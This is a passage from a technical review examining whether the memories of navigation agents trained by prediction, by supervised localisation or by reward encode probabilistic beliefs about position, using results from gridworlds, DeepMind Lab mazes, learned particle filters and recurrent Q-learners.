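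The view k steps ahead also depends on the agent's actions until then, and plain CPC has to average over all the moves the agent might make. The action-conditioned version, which Guo and colleagues call CPC|Action, adds a second GRU. This GRU starts from the memory, takes in the agent's next k actions one at a time without new views, and passes its final state to the classifier. This corresponds to running the prediction step of the Bayes filter k times without the correction step.

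A program, not the networks, controlled the agent by choosing actions at random and repeating each one between one and five times. Choosing actions therefore cannot have put a plan into the networks' memory, which rules out one alternative explanation that matched histories would otherwise have to exclude. But the experiment cannot show whether an agent would use the information to decide where to go.

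The decoder was a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a softmax over binned positions and four headings. Guo and colleagues blocked its gradients from reaching the memory, so training it on true poses could not change what the memory contained. A decoder of this size could itself perform part of the computation that combines the evidence into a belief.

### Narrowing down a position in a gridworld

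The clearest example of a changing belief comes from a square gridworld. The agent can move forward, move backward or make a quarter turn, and it sees only a 5-by-5 patch of squares centred on itself. Far from the walls, this patch is always empty.

Even an empty patch helps narrow down where the agent is. The agent sees two squares in each direction, so if no wall is visible, it must be more than two squares from every wall. If it then moves three squares forward and still sees no wall, it cannot have started within five squares of the wall ahead. In the episode that Guo and colleagues show, the decoded distribution shrinks during the early steps as the agent's actions rule out poses. At step 32 the top wall comes into view and the distribution collapses to three neighbouring states. It takes about 20 more steps to settle on a single pose.

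This is better evidence of memory than a balanced read-out in two corridors, because with an empty memory the decoder would output the same distribution for every empty patch. The three states after step 32 are also evidence of memory. Seeing a straight stretch of wall determines the agent's distance from that wall but not its position along it, so in a room much wider than the view, a distribution this narrow must also depend on earlier moves.

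Guo and colleagues show frames from one episode but do not compare the decoded distribution with the exact belief, which a Bayes filter could compute at every step because a gridworld has few poses. The comparison matters because a square room looks the same after a quarter turn. If an agent starts with an unknown heading and its view turns with it, it can never work out which wall it has found, and the exact belief keeps four peaks forever. A single pose can be the right answer only if something identifies the wall, such as a view fixed to the compass directions or a known starting heading. Guo and colleagues do not say whether the agent had such a cue, so readers cannot tell from the frames alone whether the final certainty was justified.

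### Symmetric poses in a nearly square room

For their main comparison, Guo and colleagues used four environments from DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D worlds that the agent sees in first person. "Fixed" is a room with objects in constant places, "room" and "maze" have objects that move between episodes, and "terrain" is a hilly landscape drawn from a finite set of maps. The decoder's average loss for the agent's pose on new episodes was as follows:

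| Environment | Frame prediction | CPC, 1 step | CPC, up to 30 steps | CPC with actions, 1 step | CPC with actions, up to 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.118 | 0.579 | 0.562 | 0.689 | 0.240 |
| room | 0.517 | 2.010 | 0.482 | 2.274 | 0.689 |
| maze | 0.178 | 0.622 | 0.244 | 0.638 | 0.182 |
| terrain | 1.831 | 3.393 | 2.280 | 3.348 | 1.589 |

Predicting further ahead helps the contrastive networks, except for plain CPC in the fixed environment, which hardly improves. The gain is largest in the room, where the loss of plain CPC falls by about three quarters. The real view one step ahead usually looks much like the current one, so the classifier can probably identify it by resemblance, without information about the agent's position. Frame prediction, which has to get every pixel right, does well even with a single step.

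The ranking of the three best methods is much less certain, because each figure comes from only two training runs. In the room, the results for frame prediction and CPC with up to 30 steps differ by only 0.035, while their spreads are 0.123 and 0.157. In the terrain, conditioning on actions gives a better result than frame prediction, 1.589 against 1.831, but this advantage is also smaller than the better result's spread of 0.358.

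Of the environments, the room matters most for ambiguity. It measures 9 by 10 units, and only faint pulses of light moving along the walls break its symmetry. An agent in one corner sees almost exactly what it would see in the opposite corner facing the other way. Guo and colleagues show one case from the network trained on frame prediction where the decoder's output has the same symmetry as the room, and they interpret this as uncertainty about the agent's pose.

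The averages in the table aren't enough to confirm this interpretation. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is standard in the software, a decoder that always split its probability evenly between the true pose and one other would have an average loss of 0.69, the same as action-conditioned CPC in the room. But a decoder would also average 0.69 if it gave the true pose nearly all the probability in 85 per cent of steps and only 1 per cent in the rest, which would mean it was making confident mistakes rather than representing uncertainty. A calibration plot would have distinguished the two cases.

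In these four environments, the decoder received the agent's starting pose along with the memory, to break the symmetry. An ideal observer that knew the starting pose could follow the agent from there and would rarely have reason to consider the opposite corner. So the symmetric output probably arose because the memory had lost the connection between the start of the episode and the present, or because the decoder failed to use it, rather than because the agent's history left its position ambiguous. In the loss decomposition, some of the 0.517 belongs to the divergences and not to the ideal observer's own uncertainty.

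### Two hallways

An agent in DeepMind Lab can usually see far enough to work out where it is, so Guo and colleagues built their layout with two parallel hallways to create the kind of uncertainty they had seen in the gridworld. The decoder divided the layout into a 7-by-7 grid. This time it did not receive the starting pose, which would have revealed the agent's position.

Near the exit, the read-out narrowed from two hallways to one with frame prediction and with both versions of CPC at up to 30 steps, so the result probably does not depend on one particular loss function. But with equally likely hallways, the decoder alone could have produced the two peaks in the read-out.

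Recordings of this kind could support a stronger test. An agent that moves at random will sometimes look out of a hallway and then turn back into it. It then sees the same walls as before, but its history now identifies the hallway. If the decoder gives two peaks for this view before the agent looks out and one peak afterwards, the memory must have kept what the agent saw outside. If the second peak returns as soon as the agent turns back, the earlier narrowing to one peak came from the view alone.

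### Objects that the memory drops

The experiments with objects show that a predictive memory can be very selective. In the room and the maze, where objects change places between episodes, the decoder recovered essentially nothing about their positions. It located objects accurately in the fixed environment, but Guo and colleagues suspect that it had memorised their constant positions, in which case its accuracy would not show that the memory held them.

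They suggested that the objects had too little effect on future views to be worth encoding. To test this, they built a small square room with two different objects in random places and a notch in one wall where the agent started. In one version, the agent couldn't interact with the objects. In the other, touching an object teleported the agent back to its starting point, which changed its view abruptly. With teleporting, the loss for decoding the objects' positions fell from 0.148 to 0.108 for frame prediction, from 0.168 to 0.137 for CPC with up to 30 steps, and from 0.164 to 0.086 for action-conditioned CPC.

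The frames show that without teleportation, the decoder located an object only while it was in view. With teleportation, information about the object's location persisted after the agent moved elsewhere. When the agent had seen only one of the objects, the decoded distribution for the other excluded some places where the agent had already looked.

The same selectivity should apply to places. Training pushes a network to distinguish two look-alike corridors if they lead to different views within the range of its predictions, or within the span over which training propagates errors back. If the difference lies beyond both ranges, or the agent rarely reaches it, the network can predict well while representing the two corridors as one. A decoder would then show two peaks even if the agent's history was enough to determine which corridor it was in.

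### A comparison with an ideal observer

Guo and colleagues could only compare the decoded distributions with the true pose. *Predictive Learning Induces Probabilistic Cognitive Maps*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, compares a simulated agent's memory with the belief of an ideal observer. The agent receives noisy first-person images and noisy signals about its own movement. After it was trained to predict future images, its hidden representations closely resembled the ideal observer's belief about pose. They also resembled the activity of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, in familiar and unfamiliar environments. The resemblance was significantly weaker when the agent was trained as an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its current input.

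The contrast with the autoencoder helps to identify what prediction contributes. *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* uses the same pair of objectives and writes its network as

r(t) = g(W r(t−1) + Wₒ o(t) + Wₐ a(t)),  y(t) = g(W_out r(t))

where r is the memory, o the observation, a the action and y the output. The predictive version compares y(t) with the next observation, and the autoencoder compares it with the present one. An autoencoder can do its job with W set to zero, which removes the past altogether. A predictor in a partly hidden world usually can't, because its best forecast depends on things the agent saw earlier.

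The ideal observer needs a model of what each pose looks like. Kang, Wolpert and Lengyel (2023), in *Spatial uncertainty and environmental geometry in navigation*, built an ideal observer that works directly from images. It renders the view from a pose, blurs it and adds noise, then uses how well the result matches the incoming image as the likelihood in a Bayes filter. It uses self-motion signals for the prediction step. In simulations of rodents, the observer also receives touch signals when the animal is beside a wall. Kang and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the layout, so it is uncertain only about pose.

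They also derive how much a landmark reveals about the agent's distance d from it along the line of sight:

I ∝ ε² / d⁴

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the image determines the distance, and ε is the landmark's offset from the line of sight. Doubling the distance reduces the information to one sixteenth. An observer in an enclosure is therefore most certain near the walls and least certain in the middle.

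If uncertainty depends largely on where the agent is, the ideal observer's uncertainty could be predicted from a memory that contained only a good estimate of position. A high overall resemblance between the memory and the ideal belief could therefore come from position alone. A more demanding comparison would use pairs of visits to the same spot, one after a walk along a wall and one after a long crossing with little to see. The ideal belief would be sharper after the walk along the wall, and a memory that tracks uncertainty should differ accordingly. The workshop paper's result is the most direct evidence so far that predictive training produces something like a belief about pose, but the resemblance it reports would need to survive this comparison to show that the memory tracks uncertainty as well as position.

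### Maps learned from next-image prediction

Other work on predictive training looks for a map inside the network. Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, trained a network on images from a Minecraft world of 40 by 65 lattice units. The world has a cave that serves as a landmark, a forest in which many views look alike, and a river with one bridge. The agent takes the shortest route between random points, and the network predicts the next image from the previous ones. The network receives no coordinates and no record of the agent's actions. It uses attention, not recurrent memory, to combine its encodings of past images.

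Their theoretical argument contains a belief. If x stands for a pose and I for an image, and we sum over all earlier poses, the expression they derive for the next image becomes

P(Iₖ₊₁ | I₀…Iₖ) = ∫∫ P(xₖ | I₀…Iₖ) · P(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ) · P(Iₖ₊₁ | xₖ₊₁) dxₖ dxₖ₊₁

The first factor is the belief about the present pose, the second describes how the agent moves, and the third describes what it sees at each pose. The equation shows that a belief about pose is enough to predict the next image, but not that every network that predicts well must compute such a belief. Their network is also trained on squared error, so when several images are possible, its best output is again their average.

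After training, a separate network predicted the agent's position from the internal representation. Gornet and Thomson report low errors, using as a baseline the true positions plus random noise with a standard deviation of one lattice unit. They also compared distances in the representation with distances in the world and modelled the relation as a logarithmic curve. Nearby places therefore tend to have similar representations, and the difference between representations grows more slowly as places get farther apart.

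These results concern position and the geometry of the map, and don't test whether the network encodes uncertainty. An error in the forest would look the same whether the network had encoded two possible clearings or only the wrong one. The forest would be a good place to test this, using routes that enter from different sides and a decoder that outputs a distribution over positions.

The theory behind this approach excludes exactly the situations where uncertainty persists. Gornet (2027), in *Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping*, a doctoral thesis defended in July 2026, gives conditions under which a model that predicts an agent's observations must recover the layout of its world. The conditions allow different places to produce the same observation, but they require different paths of a given length to produce different sequences of observations. The argument starts from the fact that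 an agent moves at most one step per unit of time, so observations close in time must come from places close together. The converse fails whenever a path loops back on itself.

Two identical corridors, A and B, violate the condition while the agent is inside them, because walking through either one produces the same sequence. If the paths are long enough to include the exit, the sequences differ and the condition can hold. When it does, the result guarantees that the model represents the corridors as separate places. It does not guarantee how the model divides its confidence between them while the agent is still walking, which is when a belief is needed.

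Where the agent goes also affects what a predictor learns. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent in a branching maze with 127 nodes and a reward at one of its ends. The agent normally chose actions it expected to be informative, but at each such step it switched with probability p to heading for the reward. The purely exploratory agents, with p = 0, learned the maze's transitions best and had the most orderly internal representations. The agents that reached the reward fastest had a p of about 0.025 to 0.05. When Shilova and colleagues trained the same model on the recorded paths of mice, the paths of mice that had explored more widely also produced more orderly representations, although this is only a correlation.

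The model receives its current node as an input at every step, so it never has to infer its position. The finding still matters for ambiguous places, because a network can learn to distinguish two look-alike corridors only if its training data include the spots where they differ. The random actions in Guo and colleagues' experiments provide such data more reliably than an agent that keeps to one good route.

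Some networks combine prediction with direct training on position. *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation of cognitive maps* (2025) trains one part of a network to predict the next image and another to predict relative position in a format modelled on place cells, subject to a constraint from path integration. Decoding position from such a network's memory can't show that visual prediction alone would have put it there.

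### A model whose belief needs no decoder

A clone-structured cognitive graph represents the belief explicitly. It is a hidden Markov model, a set of hidden states with probabilities for the transitions between them, in which each state produces exactly one observation. Several states, called clones, can produce the same observation. For example, the view of a blank wall could have a separate clone for each position in corridors A and B. These clones lead to different states later on, and the model learns the transitions from sequences of observations and actions.

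The correction step of the Bayes filter only has to rule out every state that isn't a clone of the latest observation and normalise the probabilities of the rest. Anyone can inspect the resulting probabilities directly, without a separate network that might add peaks.

*Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues, 2023) tested such a model in a maze of coloured tiles. The agent sees only the tile it stands on. Many tiles are red or white, and the single green tile at the centre is the goal. The model had 40 clones for each observation and learned from 10,000 steps in the maze. The agent then ran 400 trials, each starting on a random white tile with 25 steps to reach the goal. If all 40 white clones were in use and equally likely, the first observation would leave log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits of uncertainty.

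They compared two ways of planning with this belief. The greedy planner searches forward from the states the agent might be in until it finds a route to the goal, and weights each route by the probability of its starting state. The other planner uses active inference, which scores possible action sequences by how much they should reduce the agent's uncertainty and how well the expected outcomes fit its goal. In the corridor example, a reading at the exit reduces the entropy by 0.28 bits on average when the odds are even, and by 0.18 bits after one red reading. This planner would therefore assign less value to a second reading than to the first.

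In an open room with a distinctive patch in each corner, both planners reached the goal every time, and their average episode lengths did not differ significantly. In highly ambiguous surroundings, the active inference planner worked out its position significantly faster. It also succeeded more often in a T-shaped maze where a wrong turn ends the episode, because it looked at the cue before choosing an arm. Both planners used the same learned model, so its advantage came from how it used its uncertainty. Guo and colleagues' agents moved at random, so they could not have shown this kind of difference, whatever their memories contained.

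The explicit belief assigns probabilities to clones, which are states of the learned model and not necessarily places in the maze. Training may assign two clones to one tile or let one clone stand for two tiles. In the second case, the model can assign all its probability to one clone while the agent's location remains ambiguous. To find such errors, a researcher has to record the agent's true position whenever each clone is probable, which is the same information needed to train a decoder.

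## Networks trained to report where they are

A network trained to report an agent's true coordinates learns to store position, so finding position in its memory is expected. A more useful test is whether the memory contains more than the single location that the network outputs. Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, trained networks on a task where keeping only one location at a time works badly, and compared them with estimators that keep alternative locations and estimators that don't.

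### Finding a position by touch

The agent is a simulated rat that runs along random paths in an irregular ten-sided room. It can't see, but it receives noisy estimates of its speed and direction. Whenever it touches a wall, it also receives noisy readings of its distance from the wall and its angle to it. All the walls feel the same, so these readings don't reveal which wall the rat touched or where along the wall it is.

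Kanitscheider and Fiete trained a separate network for each of three versions of the task:

| Version | Room | Start | Output | Training trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation only | one familiar room, about 1 m from centre to corners | random, unknown | position | 5,000 |
| Specialised | one of 100 familiar rooms, about 0.33 m | fixed, known from training | position and identity of the room | 250,000 |
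| Generalised | a new room in every trial, about 0.33 m | origin of the coordinates | position relative to the start | 300,000 |

Each network has 256 LSTM units. Two output units compute the coordinates as weighted sums of the LSTM activities, and the loss is the mean squared error. The specialised network also has a softmax over the 100 rooms, trained with log loss. All tests used 1,000 trials with paths that did not appear in training.

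### Errors beside path integration and particle filters

In the familiar room, the benchmark is a particle filter with 1,000 particles, which receives the same noisy signals as the network and the exact wall coordinates. The network's error falls as fast as the filter's and ends at the same level, with most of the drop occurring within about five contacts.

After the first contact, the rat could be at any stretch of wall. If it then walks a metre and touches a wall again, this rules out every starting point from which the same walk would have ended on open floor or hit a wall sooner. Further contacts usually narrow the possibilities to one place in an irregular room, but in a plain rectangle, symmetry would always leave two possible places for a rat without a compass.

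Path integration alone does much worse because it can't correct for the unknown start and its error grows without limit as the noise adds up. The single hypothesis filter, as Kanitscheider and Fiete call it, is a more informative comparison. It stores one location, updates it from the egomotion signals and corrects it at each contact using the shape of the room. This overcomes part of the initial uncertainty, but the error then climbs steadily. The particle filter's beliefs in the same room are often stretched into arcs or split into several peaks, and a single location can't represent either shape.

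In new rooms, the generalised network's error is about 50 per cent higher than that of a particle filter that has the floor plan. The network has no floor plan, and even an ideal observer without one would do worse than this filter, so the network's error must be less than 50 per cent above that observer's. The network easily beats path integration, and it also beats a simple Bayesian estimator that uses only where rats tend to be across all the rooms.

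The specialised network's error rises at first, as path integration drifts from the known start. After a few contacts, the network identifies the room and its error drops to match that of a particle filter given the correct floor plan. It classifies close to 100 per cent of the rooms correctly within 200 seconds.

A particle filter that has to infer the room as well as the pose needs many more particles, since each one represents a pose in a particular room. A thousand particles spread over 100 rooms leave only about ten per room, and if those in the correct room disappear, copying the remaining particles can't replace them. Kanitscheider and Fiete judge their network comparable to a filter with 10,000 particles, although one reviewer put the figure at 4,000. Even the 10,000-particle filter sometimes settled too early on a wrong room, while the network took longer to settle and was right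 more often.

### What it takes to keep the mean right

As for the squared-error decoders, the best output for this network is the mean of the belief. If x is the true position, m the mean of the ideal belief and f the network's output, then

E‖x − f‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖m − f‖²

The first term on the right is the ideal observer's error, so a network that matches this error must output the mean of the belief for almost every history it receives. Kanitscheider and Fiete plot absolute distances and use an approximate benchmark, so their results support this conclusion only roughly.

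A network can compute the mean at one moment without storing the whole belief, but it needs to store more than the mean to keep it correct over time. For example, suppose a 10 m corridor runs from west to east, with identical niches at 2 m and 8 m and a pillar at 5 m. An agent with a compass has just touched either the pillar or a niche. If it touched the pillar, it is certainly at 5 m. If it touched a niche, it is equally likely to be at 2 m or 8 m, so the mean is also 5 m. The agent then walks 3 m east without touching anything. If it started at the pillar, it is now at 8 m. If it started at a niche, it is now at 5 m, because it would have hit the end wall if it had started at the eastern niche.

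The network's output before the walk and its input during the walk were the same in both cases, but the correct outputs afterwards differ by 3 m, so something else in its memory must have differed. Accurate localisation over a whole trial is therefore better evidence of a belief than an accurate estimate at a single moment. The network also has to combine the evidence itself, since its output units only take weighted sums.

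However, the memory could pass the corridor test by recording "the last contact was a niche" instead of two locations with probabilities. Such a record becomes unwieldy as contacts accumulate, but accuracy alone can't rule it out. Like average log loss, average error can also hide brief failures, which could occur exactly when the belief has two peaks.

The two estimators compared also differ greatly, since one keeps a single location and the other keeps 1,000 particles. A Kalman filter would fall between them, because it keeps one location and a measure of the spread around it. If a Kalman filter did nearly as well as the particle filter in this room, the network's accuracy would be evidence that it tracks its uncertainty, but hardly evidence that it represents separate peaks.

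### Spread, rooms and place fields in the hidden units

Kanitscheider and Fiete also looked for uncertainty directly in the memory. They used linear regression on the LSTM units of the localisation-only network to predict the covariance of the particle filter's belief (the variance along each axis and the covariance between the axes). The regression succeeded on held-out data. The network's training target contained only coordinates, so this is the paper's best evidence that the memory contains uncertainty as well as position.

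The covariance, like the output of a single-Gaussian decoder, gives the size of the spread but not the number of peaks. Part of the fit could also come from simpler quantities such as the number of contacts, since uncertainty falls as contacts increase. A stricter test would compare moments with the same number of contacts and the same mean position. A researcher could look for separate peaks by training a softmax decoder on the frozen memory and scoring it when the particles form two clusters.

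Early in a trial, the softmax output of the paper's specialised network gives substantial probability to several of the 100 rooms, and the number of likely rooms falls as contacts accumulate. These probabilities represent uncertainty about the room's layout rather than the network's starting position, which is always the same. The network's loss rewards accurate probabilities, whereas squared error on coordinates does not. Snapshots from one trajectory can't establish whether the probabilities are calibrated.

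Kanitscheider and Fiete's generalised network also encoded information about which room it was in, though it had never been trained to name one. They froze the network and trained only a new linear read-out to tell the 100 rooms apart. Late in each trial, the read-out was right in close to 85 per cent of cases, against 1 per cent by chance. They call this a simple form of map-building. A reviewer objected that a few identifying features of each room would be enough to tell them apart. The objection seems right, because a classifier can separate two rooms by the typical distance between contacts without any record of where the walls are.

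Many of the hidden units resemble place cells. They are active in particular parts of a room, whichever path the rat takes, and depend little on its heading. In another room the pattern changes, and units that were active together may no longer be. Neuroscientists call this global remapping. The generalised network remaps even in rooms it has never encountered, with its weights unchanged, whereas the localisation-only network has no stable pattern in new rooms. The specialised network's units vary widely in how selective they are for place, and those that most strongly drive the choice of room tend to be less selective.

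None of this depends on uncertainty. A unit that followed only the network's best estimate would have a stable place field, because the plot averages its activity over many visits. One reviewer found the lack of heading tuning unsurprising in a network that has to output position regardless of heading. Another noted that the fields lack the roughly circular shape typical of place fields in rodents.

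The memory states also vary in few independent ways, with an estimated dimension of 5.5 for the localisation-only network, 5.6 for the specialised one and 8.5 for the generalised one. The first figure doesn't show that the network's belief has a single peak, even though it is close to the five numbers needed to specify a Gaussian belief about position (two for the mean and three for the covariance). The possible beliefs about which of two corridors the agent is in lie along a line, which has dimension one, yet nearly all of them have two peaks. In *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2025) later studied simultaneous location hypotheses in mice.

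### Much training in similar rooms

The machine-learning conference NIPS (2017) accepted the paper and published its three reviews. One reviewer argued that the network had presumably seen enough paths and room variations in its many training trials to do well on most test cases, and that success in totally different environments would be more interesting. The reviewer kept this objection after reading the authors' reply, and a second reviewer came to share it. The third called the work important and impressive but doubted whether the network would cope with rooms of very different sizes.

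Every test path was new, and the generalised network was also tested in new rooms with its weights fixed, so it can't have succeeded by looking up stored trajectories. But the same random process generated all the rooms, and Kanitscheider and Fiete credit the network's success to strong expectations learned from statistically similar rooms.

Extensive training doesn't count against the idea that the network has a belief about its position, since an ideal observer also needs a prior over rooms and would do badly with a wrong one. It is a stronger objection to the claim that the network learned a general method for localisation and mapping. A network could learn an update that approximates the Bayes filter only when walks and contacts follow their usual timing. Larger rooms would test this, because contacts would be further apart.

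*Denoising Particle Filters* (Röstel and Bäuml, 2026) reports a test of this kind on robot arms and hands that track objects, rather than on navigators. A GRU and a transformer were each given an output layer that produces 100 particles from the network's memory, so that either could express a distribution with several peaks. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true state, computed by placing a narrow Gaussian around each particle. A cluster of particles halfway between two possible places scores badly under this loss, although it would be the best answer under squared error.

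In one task, an arm pushes three cylinders around a table. During training, a camera image was available in 20 per cent of steps. Röstel and Bäuml then cut this to 2 per cent (lower scores are better):

| Estimator | Images in 20% of steps | Images in 2% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRU with particles | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Transformer with particles | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Denoising particle filter | 0.3 | 2.8 |

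The denoising filter, their own method, learns the motion and the measurements from individual steps and combines them with an explicit Bayesian update. With fewer images the cylinders' positions are less certain, so even a perfect estimator's score would rise. But the GRU tied with the filter under training conditions and fell well behind it when images became rare. A recurrent network can therefore match a filter's accuracy without learning an update that works equally well at other rates of evidence. The same may be true of Kanitscheider and Fiete's network, which matched a filter in familiar conditions.

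### Localisers that output several places

More recent localisation systems often represent several possible positions in their output. Many learned particle filters are trained on mazes in DeepMind Lab, with the starting position unknown. *PyDPF* (2025) uses a version in which the network receives camera images and the robot's exact movements over 100 steps, and is trained on the robot's true positions. Knowing the exact movements makes the problem easier than the rat's, since a robot that has found its position can't lose it again.

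*DiffPF* (Wan and Zhao, 2025) replaces the filter's correction step with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples through many small adjustments. At each step, the system moves the old particles according to the robot's action, combines them with features of the new image, and generates a new set of particles from the result. If two places fit the evidence, the particles can land in both. On a maze task with strongly multimodal beliefs, Wan and Zhao report an 82.8 per cent improvement in accuracy over earlier learned filters. However, the system's final estimate is the unweighted average of the particles, which can lie between two candidate places, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether each place received the right share of particles.

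Kramer, Talbot and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-based Monte Carlo Localization in Construction Meshes*, separate what one observation reveals from what history adds. Their network takes a single laser scan and outputs five weighted Gaussians, along with a confidence β between 0 and 1. If p is the density that the Gaussians give to the true position and V is the volume of the building, the loss is

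−log [β · p + (1 − β) / V]

When the scan fits too many places for five Gaussians, the network can lower β and fall back on "anywhere in the building". A separate filter with 1,000 particles combines the outputs over time. It also moves five particles to the centres of the latest Gaussians at every step, which lets it recover after it has settled on the wrong place. The share of estimates within 1 m of the true position was as follows:

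| Building | One scan | Filter, 10 steps after a restart | Filter, running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilti, mostly open hall | 47% | 89% | 91% |
| Apartment, two floors | 71% | 85% | 86% |
| Stairwell, three floors | 57% | 61% | 73% |
| Aesch, two near-identical floors | 19% | 32% | 42% |

History helps in every building, but ten steps of it resolve much less ambiguity in the two most repetitive ones. In Aesch, 17 per cent of the continuous filter's estimates are off by 2 to 4 m. That could be the height of a storey, which would fit if the filter had placed the agent in the matching room on the wrong floor.

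Removing the confidence output also lowers the continuous filter's figures, to 49, 81, 61 and 33 per cent. The network gives lower confidence in hallways and staircases, where its errors are larger. But Kramer and colleagues score only the best position, so their figures don't measure whether a Gaussian with weight 0.3 is correct 30 per cent of the time. Their filter also received the true movements with added noise, because some recordings lacked the robot's own motion estimates.

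The network in this system keeps no memory between scans. The particles represent the possible positions, and anyone can inspect them without a decoder. *From Uncertainty to Determinism* (2026) relies even less on history. It generates several candidate poses by matching a camera image to a floor plan. A second network, trained to recognise finer correspondences between image and plan, then chooses among them. This can separate places that look alike only to a coarse matcher, but not places that give exactly the same observation.

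## Agents trained only by reward

In reinforcement learning, the training signal is a reward, such as food at the end of a corridor. The network is not trained to predict the agent's position or its next view. Training therefore favors keeping a location hypothesis in memory only if it helps the agent collect reward. A hypothesis that doesn't help may still survive because nothing in training removes it.

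### When reward keeps two places apart

Suppose a sign at the entrance always correctly names the corridor, A or B. The two corridors then look identical for ten steps, and both end in food. In both corridors, the best action is always to walk on, so an agent that immediately forgets the sign loses no reward. A decoder trained on that agent's memory outputs 0.5 for each corridor, with a loss of 1 bit. An ideal observer given the full history would assign probability 1 to the correct corridor, so in the loss decomposition the whole bit is information lost by the memory.

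If the food is on the left at the end of A and on the right at the end of B, the agent has to remember the sign for the whole walk, even though the best action is the same in both corridors until the last step. More generally, two histories can share one memory state without losing reward if the same policy is optimal after both, whatever the agent later observes.

Many algorithms also train the network to estimate values, which can require it to remember more than choosing good actions does. The value of a situation is the expected sum of future rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. Suppose the food is worth 4, γ is 0.98, and corridor B is two steps longer than A. Walking on is still right in both, but the value at the entrance is 3.34 in A and 3.20 in B. The network therefore has to remember the sign to output the correct value, even though it can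 choose the right action without it.

But values are averages, so they can hide separate peaks in a belief, just as a decoded coordinate can. An agent that gives even odds to the ten-step and twelve-step corridors assigns a value of 3.27, the same as if it were certain of an eleven-step corridor. The correct values for the two beliefs differ only later, when the food appears or fails to appear after ten steps.

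### Measuring the belief in a recurrent Q-learner

Lambrechts and colleagues tested networks that learn values. In Q-learning, Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. Training moves the network's estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(h′, a′)

where r is the reward just received and h′ is the history one step later. The networks received only the latest action and observation at each step. Lambrechts and colleagues compared five types of recurrent cell, including the LSTM, the GRU and two cells designed to hold information for a long time.

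In Lambrechts and colleagues' T-shaped maze, a sign at the start shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end. The corridor is 50 or 100 squares long and looks the same throughout. Finding the treasure gives a reward of 4, and hitting a wall gives −0.1. In a stochastic version, the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3 at each step. Because the maze has a limited number of squares, they could compute the exact belief with a Bayes filter.

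In the other task, Mountain Hike, the agent starts near one corner of a square map and has to reach a summit near the opposite corner. It observes only a noisy reading of its altitude relative to the summit. The reward is that relative altitude, which is never positive, so the agent should climb quickly and stay on the ridges. Each move covers 0.1 units on a map 2 units wide, with added noise of 0.05. In Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also starts with one of four headings, chosen at random and never shown to it, and its moves are relative to that heading. The position is continuous, so a particle filter approximated the belief.

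To estimate the mutual information between memory and belief, Lambrechts and colleagues trained a further network, T, which receives a memory vector m and a belief b and outputs a score. Some of its inputs are real pairs from the same moment, and others combine the memory from one moment with the belief from another. For any scoring network,

I(m; b) ≥ E[T(m, b)] over real pairs − log E[exp T(m, b)] over shuffled pairs

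Training maximizes the right-hand side. If the memory contains no information about the belief, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, so the bound cannot rise above zero. A low estimate can mean either that the memory contains little information about the belief or that T failed to detect it.

### Information that grows with the return

The estimated information rose during training in every task, and networks with more of it tended to earn more. The correlations below pool all cell types and stages of training:

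| Task | What remains uncertain in the ideal belief | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 squares | nothing | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 squares | nothing | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 squares, random moves | position along the corridor | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | position | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | position and heading | 0.60 | 0.62 |

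In both T-mazes without random moves, no network with less than 5 bits of information about the belief reached the maximum return. But the task requires far less than 5 bits. An agent can solve the maze by walking right until it sees the junction and then turning as the sign indicated. If the agent visits each square equally often, a memory holding only the sign and the current observation has about 1.3 bits of information about the belief.

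The networks' extra information probably comes from learning values. In the 50-square maze, the value rises from 1.46 at the start to 4 at the junction, so a network that outputs it correctly has to tell apart squares that look identical and call for the same move. An agent that always walks right can tell them apart by counting its steps. Lambrechts and colleagues note that a Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does, so their result may not hold for agents trained without values.

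Training changed what the GRU's memory retained, and not only where the agent went. Where the agent went could have explained the growth in mutual information by itself, because a poor agent early in training may spend its time near the start. Its beliefs then vary little, which limits how much information its memory can have about them. As the agent improves, it visits more of the maze, and the limit rises. To test this explanation, Lambrechts and colleagues fed the GRU histories from agents that took some or all of their actions at random. A fully random policy produces the same mix of histories at every stage of training, yet the mutual information still grew. It was lower the more randomly the agent moved.

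### Information that fades when it earns nothing

To see whether the networks track everything or only what affects reward, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables unrelated to the task. Each was a random walk that the agent observed with noise at every step. During training, information about the belief over the task's variables rose, while information about the belief over the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy in the T-maze.

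The information about irrelevant variables did not fall to zero, and with four of them in the T-maze it stayed above the information about the relevant ones. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to the high entropy of the random walks. An ideal filter for such a walk also soon settles on giving the latest observation 62 per cent of the weight, so a memory that only reflects its current input already contains much information about the belief. The direction of change is therefore more informative than comparing the two totals.

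These results support the argument about look-alike corridors but don't test it directly. The irrelevant variables had their own observations and were independent of the agent's position, whereas the difference between two look-alike places is part of the agent's position. The closest evidence comes from El Asri and Trischler's experiments, in which two-dimensional memories merged two states with the same best action. Blind agents seem to show a related loss, since their memories retain little about detours.

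A reward-trained memory may also retain useless distinctions, since forgetting may be slow and a large network can keep a sign that it never needs. We can tell whether two decoded peaks come from forgetting only by comparing them with the ideal belief for the same history.

### Many bits, but perhaps only one peak

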